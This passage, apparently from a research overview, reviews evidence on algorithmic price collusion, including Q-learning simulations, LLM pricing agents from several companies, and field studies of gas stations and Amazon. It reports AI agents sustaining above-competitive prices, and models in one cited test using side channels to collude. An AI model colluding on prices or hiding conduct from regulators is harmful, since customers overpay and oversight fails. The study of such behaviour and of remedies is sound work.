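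In the most direct test so far, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market and then switched off learning. After a forced price cut, prices fell and then returned, as in 2020, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other program responded much as it had to a price cut, dropping its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 before both prices returned. This weakens the case that the extra drop after a small cut is punishment, since the programs react sharply even to a change that helps them. It doesn't rule out punishment, because a punishment rule could in principle react to any change. In 89 percent of pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano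 and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92 percent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

A stronger objection is that a firm could earn more by departing from the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable long-term plan against each program's fixed strategy. On average, a firm following that plan would earn 17.5 percent more than it would by going along with the high prices. The programs' reactions make a single price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned series of cuts can still increase profit. In another test, the researchers matched each program with a scripted rival that used a grim trigger, meaning it started at a high price and stopped cooperating permanently once undercut. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the programs had undercut the rival and lost its cooperation.

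These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reported that about half the sessions ended in an equilibrium and that the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of profit on average by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier measure covered changes to one price at a time. Their own programs also had less time to reach stable behavior. When the researchers trained five pairs until they were stable, as in the original experiment, the available gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the evidence so far suggests that these prices stay high largely because neither program tries the strategies that would beat the other.

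### Would it work outside a simulation?

The most obvious practical problem is how long learning takes. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to complete 850,000 rounds, and one that changed it every five minutes would need eight. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, which first circulated in 2022, object that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over timescales irrelevant to the firm's own goal. With d at 0.95, a dollar earned 100 rounds from now is worth less than a cent today, so a firm with that goal would not wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for collusive profits.

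Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. Hettich (2021) found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs could collude significantly faster if they used deep learning, which estimates values with a neural network instead of filling in a table cell by cell.

Training in a simulation only partly prepares a program for a real rival, because most of what it learns is specific to the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test with learning switched off and measured prices instead of profits. The average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of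 the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A company therefore could not install a ready-trained program and expect high prices at once. The program would have to adapt to the actual rival over tens of thousands of rounds, which at five-minute intervals means months of selling at real prices.

Den Boer and colleagues also point out that the two firms in these experiments use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. In practice, that much synchronization might itself require a cartel agreement. The 10,000 combinations of settings tested in the 2020 paper only partly answer this objection, because both programs had the same settings each time. The paper also reports tests with different settings for each program, but it describes competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open question.

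The number of available prices matters too. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the amount of training fixed, they found a steeper decline, from 64 percent of the way to the monopoly price with 15 prices to 24 percent with 100. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two firms take turns setting prices. The firms could settle into collusion when they had few prices to choose from, but with more options their prices increasingly moved in cycles that still stayed above the competitive level.

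It isn't clear that companies use Q-learning to set prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner write in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) that there is no evidence that it is particularly important or widespread in pricing. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27 percent of companies that sell repricing software say their algorithms learn by themselves, but that could describe many different methods. In field studies of real markets, which a later section covers, researchers usually can't see the algorithm either.

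The last objection is that a rival could easily exploit a Q-learning program. Den Boer and colleagues report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better than Q-learning, so a company would have good reason to switch. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that there was very little scope for exploiting a fully trained program, but the 2026 results suggest otherwise. However, exploitation by a smarter rival does not necessarily bring prices down.

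### Which learning rules lead to competition

Until recently, the debate was mostly about Q-learning. In theoretical work, much of it from 2025 and 2026, researchers study more generally which kinds of learning can lead to high prices. They classify algorithms by regret, the extra profit a firm could have made by charging different prices, given what its rivals charged. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the two standard versions. External regret, also called best-in-hindsight regret, is how much more the firm would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one price with another wherever it occurred, such as charging $9 every time it had charged $10. An algorithm has "no regret" of either kind if the average regret per round shrinks to zero over time.

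Suppose two shops sell the same e-book, which costs nothing to copy. Each day, two new customers are each willing to pay up to $10 for it. Both buy from the cheaper shop, or one buys from each if the prices are equal. Over 100 days, the shops' prices are always equal: $4 on 34 days, $6 on 30 days and $10 on 36 days. Each shop sells one copy a day and earns $676 in total.

No single whole-dollar price would have earned either shop more than it made. The best, $4, would have brought in $664. The shops therefore have no external regret, even though the average price is $6.76 for something that costs nothing to supply. Their swap regret is large, because either shop could have earned $288 more by charging $9 on the 36 days when both charged $10 and making both sales on those days.

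*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to markets where the cheapest firm gets every customer. If two firms have equal costs and both use algorithms with no swap regret, the price falls almost to cost. Whenever a firm charges much more than cost and its rival charges the same or less, the firm would have earned more by swapping that price for a lower one, so high prices can't last without swap regret. Some pairs of algorithms with only the weaker guarantee, no external regret, can keep prices high, though the paper doesn't show that ordinary ones do. The profits such algorithms can sustain shrink quickly as more firms enter, and in the researchers' calculations they are negligible with more than five firms.

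Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, obtained similar results for the logit market of the 2020 experiment. They define a broad class of algorithms that rarely use a price once another price would have earned more in nearly every past round. When two such algorithms compete, prices end up close to the competitive level. The class includes every algorithm with no swap regret and several standard methods that guarantee only low external regret. It also includes versions that remember past prices, so memory alone doesn't lead to collusion.

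Q-learning falls outside this class because it counts future profits. It can pass up a sale today if its table shows that undercutting leads to a worse state tomorrow. The phone-case program stopped undercutting in this way. Nisan and Zerah attribute collusion by Q-learning programs to this foresight, though the October 2026 tests suggest that the programs don't look ahead very well.

Simulations mostly agree with the theory. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest firm gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices, and two of the three exceptions involved UCB. (Language models, the subject of the next section, could keep prices high even in this market.) But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach competitive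 prices. The objection about time therefore applies to competition too, since customers could be overcharged for years while the algorithms learn.

For the guarantees to keep prices low, both firms' algorithms must also have them. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider a firm that installs a no-regret algorithm and leaves it running, while its rival chooses prices with that algorithm in mind. The rival can draw each price at random from a fixed range that includes high prices. The algorithm then learns that it can charge high prices too and still make sales. The random prices don't respond to anything the first firm does, so they contain no threat, yet both firms earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly profit. Numerical examples suggest that prices could reach at least 74 percent of the monopoly level. The result holds even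 if the first firm's algorithm has no swap regret.

Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that a regulator could audit every seller for swap regret. The firm with the random prices would fail the audit, because it could have earned more by swapping some of them for others. The regulator would probably have to look for such cases itself, because the firm with the no-regret algorithm also profits from the high prices and so has no reason to complain.

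## Language models as pricing agents

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to follow instructions. A seller can turn one into a pricing agent without changing the model, by using ordinary software to send it a written prompt and post the price it returns.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built agents of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and several later experiments borrow their design. Each round, the model receives a prompt with an instruction to maximize long-run profit, the cost per unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also includes both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the past 100 rounds, along with two short files of plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round. The model then writes out its reasoning, rewrites both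 files and sets a price.

The notes matter because the model retains nothing between rounds. An agent that was the only seller in its market found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them.

Unlike the Q-learning programs in the previous section, a language model has already processed a lot of text about prices, costs and competitors, so it can start from a sensible price and use a short sales history. With no rival, OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds. A shop that changed its price every hour would finish those rounds in about four days, compared with 97 years for a typical Q-learning session.

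### Two prompts for GPT-4

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the simulated market from the 2020 Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents could communicate only through their prices. They did not have the demand formula, and they were not told that their rival was also software.

The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in their last few lines. The "profit prompt" told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "sales prompt" encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

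Each prompt was tested in 21 runs of 300 rounds, with prices averaged over the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profit was close to what a monopolist would earn.

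The sales prompt gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents given either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. A merchant could write either prompt in good faith, and asking the model about the risk of collusion wouldn't help, because ChatGPT, running GPT-4, said it would not lead a seller into it.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when each firm used a different prompt. In that last case, the firm with the sales prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. In auctions, agents often bid well below an item's value if told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and about the full value if told that higher bids win more often.

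In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both above the competitive price of 1.47. Profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, well below the near-monopoly profits that GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt.

### Do the agents avoid price wars?

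Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected the agents' prices.

The researchers went back to an early round of a finished run, deleted the agent's notes and inserted one sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. Then they asked the agent for a new price. They did this with three sentences, in 12 early rounds, for both agents in all 42 runs. On average the new price was 0.039 higher than the original. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the old notes can't explain both results, because the researchers deleted them every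 time.

The notes therefore influence prices, although the effect of 0.039 is only about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. The effect of one inserted sentence could add up over many rounds, but the experiment measured only the next price.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was associated with a price about 1 cent lower in the next round. With the sales prompt, the difference was about a fifth of a cent. Such small reactions would hardly deter a rival from cutting its price, though the averages may hide stronger responses to large cuts. The researchers also did not force one agent to cut its price and observe how the other responded, as in the best-known Q-learning test.

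### When the sellers differ

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same model, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied these one at a time in the same market. The agents used an openly available DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt set the weight on the next round's profit at 0.95 for a patient agent and zero for an impatient one. Each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The results are averages of ten runs.

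| Sellers | Final price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
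| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

The effect of patience fits the condition for tacit collusion in the previous section, because an impatient seller has no reason to give up a sale today. Fish and colleagues had given GPT-4 a vaguer instruction, that earlier profit is better than later profit, and prices hardly changed.

Missing data matters because a seller can't respond to a price cut it doesn't notice. If a rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the patience condition becomes

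d ≥ (πD − πC)/[πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)]

In the phone-case example, d must be at least 0.6 when the rival always notices. When the rival notices only half the time, d must be at least 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. In one typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other agent, which could, settled just below at 1.55.

When the two agents differed in model size, prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the final price was almost the same. Both agents were patient and saw the same data, so neither had a special reason to undercut. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model changed its price only 48 times in the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one changed its price 83 times and gradually moved toward the larger model's price. A steady price from one seller gives the other a price to match, much as small firms follow a market leader.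 Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one moved to 1.75 and took more of the sales.

The paper's title overstates how fragile these high prices are. Keppo and colleagues ran five repeats of the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Two patient agents charged 2.31, 57 percent above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, but both are still above the monopoly price.

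### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 36 percent above the two-firm competitive price with three patient agents, 11 percent above it with four and 3 percent above it with five. The competitive price is lower with more firms. The table uses the same demand formula to calculate the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of firms.

| Agents | Final price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
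|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three agents ended up at exactly the monopoly price. Five agents never settled, and the 1.51 is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round, so the average customer paid somewhat more. Adding competitors still lowered prices, but even five agents did not reach the competitive price within 1,000 rounds.

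### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues tested language models in the same tougher market they used for standard algorithms, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. The agents, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, were given a cost of €2.00 and could charge up to €7.20, the most that customers would pay. Competition should push the price down to between €2.00 and €2.52.

One kind of agent worked much like the agents Fish and colleagues used. It received every price from the past 100 rounds, including its rival's, and set a new price each round. When two of these agents competed, prices stayed so high that consumers kept only 15 percent of the gains from trade.

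The other kind received a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the software drew prices at random from that distribution until the next update. This design needs far fewer calls to the model, so it's cheaper to run. When two of these agents competed, prices fell close to cost and consumers kept 95 percent of the gains.

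To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the original market with differentiated products. Having the agent produce probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history each cut the markup above the competitive price roughly in half. With all the changes combined, prices were 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had just five runs, and results varied widely between them, so these effect sizes are rough.

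The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, at least 96 percent of the notes discussed the rival, whether the agent produced one price or a distribution. When they saw summaries instead and rival prices were hidden, at most 6 percent did.

Sellers may have good reason to adopt the cheaper version. Over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting the other program while that program was still experimenting. The agent that set a price every round did worse against an algorithm that used the agent's price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. That algorithm priced just below the agent's high price and took 71 percent of the profit.

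### High prices that a rival undercuts

When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of agents, they often saw a pattern they call **anchor-and-harvest**. One agent holds or repeatedly returns to a high price, the anchor. The other charges slightly less and takes the customers.

In one run, the agent with the full history competed with an agent that worked from summaries but could also see its rival's prices and updated every round. For the last 100 rounds, the first agent charged the maximum of €7.20. The second matched that price in about two thirds of those rounds and charged €6.94 in the rest. They split the customers when their prices were equal, and the second agent got all of them at €6.94, so it earned 66 percent of the profit. Customers benefited little from the undercutting, paying €7.12 on average, €0.08 below the maximum.

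The first agent could have earned more in any one round by undercutting in turn. Agents of this type often wrote that doing so would lead the rival to lower its future prices.

When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell to €5.20. The first agent sometimes undercut the second to win back customers, then returned to a high price, and the second followed it down and back up. The second agent could still learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 percent of the profit.

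Each pairing ran only once, so these results show what can happen but not how often. Runs with more sellers were just as varied. Three agents with full histories repeatedly cut prices and raised them again, while four such agents all charged the maximum from round 74 onward.

### Mixing models from different companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a larger study, gives a better idea of what happens when competitors use different companies' models. It placed low-cost models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek in a four-firm version of the original market. It tested eleven combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds and could carry forward a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each.

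The table shows the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the competitive level and 100 percent at the monopoly level. The last column averages the results for markets where all four firms used one of the models in the mix.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average of the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | – |
| Gemini only | 72% | – |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | – |
| GPT only | −15% | – |
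| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

The figure for GPT alone is negative because, in most of those runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. The average price was 2.62, compared with a monopoly price of 2.05, so both the firms and their customers did worse than under competition.

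Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average gain was 31 percent in the mixed markets and 40 percent in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixes of Gemini with another model did better than the single-model average, and the market with all four models did much worse, but none of the seven mixing effects remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

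Later prices depended heavily on the opening price. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. The agents cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After those rounds, Gemini lowered its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. Prices in these markets apparently stay high more because the agents stop reacting than because the threat of retaliation deters undercutting.

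That allows an agent to profit from a rival's high price, as in the anchor-and-harvest runs. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than DeepSeek or Claude because both undercut it by a few cents. A regulator that looked only at which firm earned the most could miss the one keeping prices high.

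### Attempts to bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt without explaining how to follow it. With the instruction, two patient agents charged 1.04 instead of 2.31, where the cost was 1. At 1.04, a firm earns about a tenth of its normal competitive profit, so few sellers would choose to include the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could check which prompts firms use.

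Warnings had less effect in other experiments. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) first repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the sales prompt, but the overcharge was smaller than with GPT-4. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 percent with the sales prompt. The average price with the sales prompt was below the competitive level. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them.

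Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. Their agents chose how much of each product to sell instead of setting prices, and they could collude by dividing the products between them. The three studies used different models, wording and markets, so it is hard to tell why a ban worked so well in one and not in another. A seller can't assume that one sentence in a prompt will prevent collusion.

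Changing what the agents earn worked better. Garra deducted expected damages from their profits, following an economic model in which the penalty grows with the overcharge. This makes each further price increase less profitable, whereas a fixed fine costs the same however high the price goes. With the deduction, prices under the profit prompt came close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer significant. Adding another active seller had an even larger effect, lowering prices under both prompts to below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant.

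Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested outside enforcement with a separate program that checked market results for signs of collusion, applied penalties from a published set of rules, and kept a permanent log. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 percent to 5.6 percent, with 90 runs in each condition. An enforcer in a simulation has complete records and can impose penalties immediately, but real regulators usually have neither advantage.

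A platform could also give pricing agents delayed or summarized market data instead of rivals' individual prices, as Bichler and colleagues suggest. This should make price matching harder, but their anchor-and-harvest runs show that an agent can sometimes find a profitable high price from its own sales alone.

### From simulated shops to real ones

Most of these experiments use the same demand formula with nearly the same numbers, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. Language models may also have learned from published work on algorithmic collusion, and Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that this work influences the agents' prices. If so, similar behavior could appear in real shops, but the models might also be responding to a textbook problem that real shops seldom resemble.

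Real sellers have limited stock, many products, and customers who have to search for offers, and they change prices at different times. Some of these differences from the experiments by Fish and colleagues could make high prices harder to maintain, and others easier. The agents in those experiments couldn't send messages, for example, but real agents may have email or other tools. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

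Some companies appear to have started using such systems, but few details are available. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. These reports don't establish that a language model chooses the final price, and Delta says its analysts review the tool's recommendations.

The clearest example is Project Vend, a small experiment in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a real shop, as Keppo and colleagues note. According to Bichler and colleagues, the company released a template in September 2026 for agents that can prepare price changes for a merchant to approve. The experiments have no approval step, so every price takes effect automatically. A merchant might reject a price that looks too high, but might equally approve one that has been profitable for months.

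OpenAI's store for customized chatbots includes some that help with pricing. If competing merchants choose the same one, they could end up using identical instructions without having spoken to each other. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that pricing by language models was still too new to have produced much public data, so its effect on what customers pay is unknown.

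## Evidence from gas stations, online shops and rented homes

Sellers used simpler pricing software long before language models existed, so economists can look for its effects in prices that people actually paid. This is difficult because companies seldom disclose which software they use or when they started using it, and the companies that buy it may differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, if a gas station hires an ambitious manager who installs pricing software and also renovates the shop, an outsider who sees its profits rise can't tell which change was responsible.

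To identify which sellers use pricing software, some researchers have looked for sudden changes in how a seller's prices moved. Others have obtained a software company's records or pieced together its customer list from press releases. Even when researchers can show that software raised prices, they still have to explain how. The software may have weakened competition, or it may only have responded sooner to rising demand.

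### Gas stations

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government agency. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, but stations can also use the data to see what their rivals charge. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

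The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose behavior changed abruptly. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title as the paper. The team tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how its prices responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if those weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two measures. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

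The researchers used an instrumental variable to separate the effect of the software from the effect of a good manager or a changing neighborhood. An instrumental variable here is something that affects whether a station adopts the software but is otherwise unrelated to its profits. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may train its stations or subsidize a new technology, which makes a station more likely to adopt it whatever its own circumstances. The method fails if the brand changed something else at the same time, such as its discounts. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality as the instrument instead and got similar but somewhat larger results.

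Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 percent on average. However, the effect depended on whether a station had competitors and what they did. Assad and colleagues gave the most detail in their December 2020 working paper:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station in the postcode, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
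| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per liter, or 38% |

Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by 4 cents per liter, or €2 for a 50-liter tank. If the software had only helped stations forecast demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The working paper found no such benefit for these stations, and their highest prices fell.

The timing also suggests weaker competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Better forecasting should raise margins almost at once, whereas programs that learn by trial and error, like those in the Q-learning simulations, may need a long time to reach high prices. But station owners may also take a year to find the best settings, which could explain the delay instead.

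After both stations had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of its own, but their response to price increases did not change. Assad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Part of the result comes from the method, because faster reaction to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. But that can't explain why stations reacted faster only to price cuts.

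The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Assad and her coauthors reported that margins rose by 28 percent where both stations adopted. The December 2020 paper put the increase at 38 percent and counted 30 percent of stations as adopters, using three measures instead of four. The final version, which includes markets with three stations, puts it at almost 40 percent where every station adopted. Because the data end in December 2018, the researchers saw only about six months of higher margins in a market that adopted in mid-2017. They also couldn't tell whether neighboring stations had bought the same program.

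In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) had better information about adoption because he knew which algorithm each Swedish station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a few stations used AI. They changed their prices much more often than before, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Three of the four major chains used simpler, rule-based programs from outside suppliers. Because so few stations used AI, the Swedish data can't show what happens when all the stations in a market adopt it, which is where the German study found its largest effect.

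### Fast and slow online shops

Software can also raise prices without learning anything, by reacting faster than a competitor does. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) worked out how this happens and compared the theory with prices at large online retailers.

The two coffee shops from earlier are at opposite ends of a mile-long street. If each sets one price for everyone and both choose at the same time, they charge $1 above cost. With 80 customers, each shop serves 40 and makes $40. Now suppose the first shop can change its price only once a week, while the second has software that keeps adjusting its price to whatever earns the most given the first shop's price.

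If the slow shop raised its markup to $1.50 and the fast shop stayed at $1, the slow shop would keep only 20 customers and earn $30. But the fast shop's most profitable response is to raise its own markup to $1.25. The slow shop then keeps 30 customers and earns $45, while the fast shop serves 50 and earns $62.50. Both shops earn more than they did at $1, and every customer pays at least 25 cents more.

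The fast shop does what is best for it at each moment, and the slow shop takes that into account when it sets its price. The slow shop also has less reason to cut its price, because the fast shop would cut its own within the hour. Neither shop has agreed to anything or threatened the other. The fast shop ends up cheaper, so it looks like the competitive one. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that a fast algorithm can raise prices at every firm even though its owner charges less than the others.

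Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for over-the-counter allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. They identified each retailer's pricing technology from when its prices changed. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the retailer that updated daily charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 percent more.

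The theory predicts that slower retailers will charge more, but a 30 percent gap might also reflect better service or customers who don't compare prices. To estimate the effect on the whole market, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to average prices and market shares, then simulated what would happen if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They concluded that the difference in technology raised prices by 5 percent on average and profits by 10 percent, and reduced consumer surplus by 4 percent. These figures depend on the model, since nobody has observed the same five retailers without the technology.

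### Repricing on Amazon

Several sellers can offer the same product on a single Amazon page, and the site usually sends buyers to the cheapest. Many sellers therefore hire a repricing company, whose software tracks the other offers and changes the seller's price within minutes. Most of these programs follow simple rules, such as pricing one cent below the cheapest rival but never below a set minimum.

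Musolff studied repricing tools in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using data from one repricing company that recorded when each client switched the software on. Sellers who started using a tool cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by nearly 10 percent. Some sellers may have adopted the software because they already wanted to lower their prices, but the tools' first effect was probably good for buyers.

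Sellers don't want an endless price war, so repricing companies developed "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers of the same shoes keep undercutting each other until one reaches its minimum of $60. Its software then raises the price to $80. Because the other seller's software is still set to stay a cent below the cheapest rival, it raises its price to $79.99, and the undercutting starts again.

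When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. That increase would cancel out the initial fall of nearly 10 percent, though the two figures come from different groups of products. In one example, Amazon and an outside seller took turns cutting the price of a running shoe by a few cents, then raised it again, in a cycle of about 100 minutes. The outside seller kept a margin of about 35 percent, although the shoes were identical.

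Musolff's model suggests that when sellers choose among the available rules, the average price over a cycle ends up at the monopoly price. Such cycles were still fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool, but they could become much more common if the technology stays as it is.

Algorithms that set prices may also affect what sellers spend on advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that the association between algorithm use and higher prices weakened as shoppers' estimated search costs rose. One possible reason is that the algorithms learn to bid less for advertising, and sellers pass some of the savings on to buyers.

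### Project Nessie

A large seller can also raise its price first and rely on other shops' software to follow. The FTC alleges that Amazon did this with an algorithm codenamed Project Nessie. According to the complaint, quoted by GeekWire, the algorithm predicted which products other online stores would also raise prices on if Amazon did, and Amazon then raised its prices on those products and kept them high if the other stores followed.

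According to Gizmodo, the FTC says that Amazon ran the Nessie program from 2015 to 2019 and that other stores follow its price increases at least 20 percent of the time. If they follow only about one increase in five, the program was valuable because it picked the right products. Publishers Weekly's *Taking a Closer Look at the FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2023) reports that Amazon estimated in 2018 that Nessie added $334 million a year to its profits, including nearly $57 million from books, and calculated a total of more than $1 billion from 2016 through 2018. These sums don't include any amount shoppers overpaid at the stores that followed Amazon's increases.

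The complaint also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off when it expected outside scrutiny and back on when it thought nobody was watching (Fortune, 2023). Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes this tool". It says Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the project years ago because it didn't work as intended. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a program is interrupting a price war or raising prices, so judging Nessie depends largely on how low prices would have gone without it. The trial is scheduled for late March 2027, but the parties are arguing about whether to postpone it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

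This evidence all comes from particular products or companies. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams and coauthors (2026) looked at US companies more broadly. They counted a company as an adopter of AI pricing if it advertised a job that involved pricing and required AI skills. Adopters' markups and sales grew faster than those of other companies. But larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt, and they might have raised their markups anyway. A job advertisement also doesn't show whether the company ever used AI to set a price.

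### How shared rental software works

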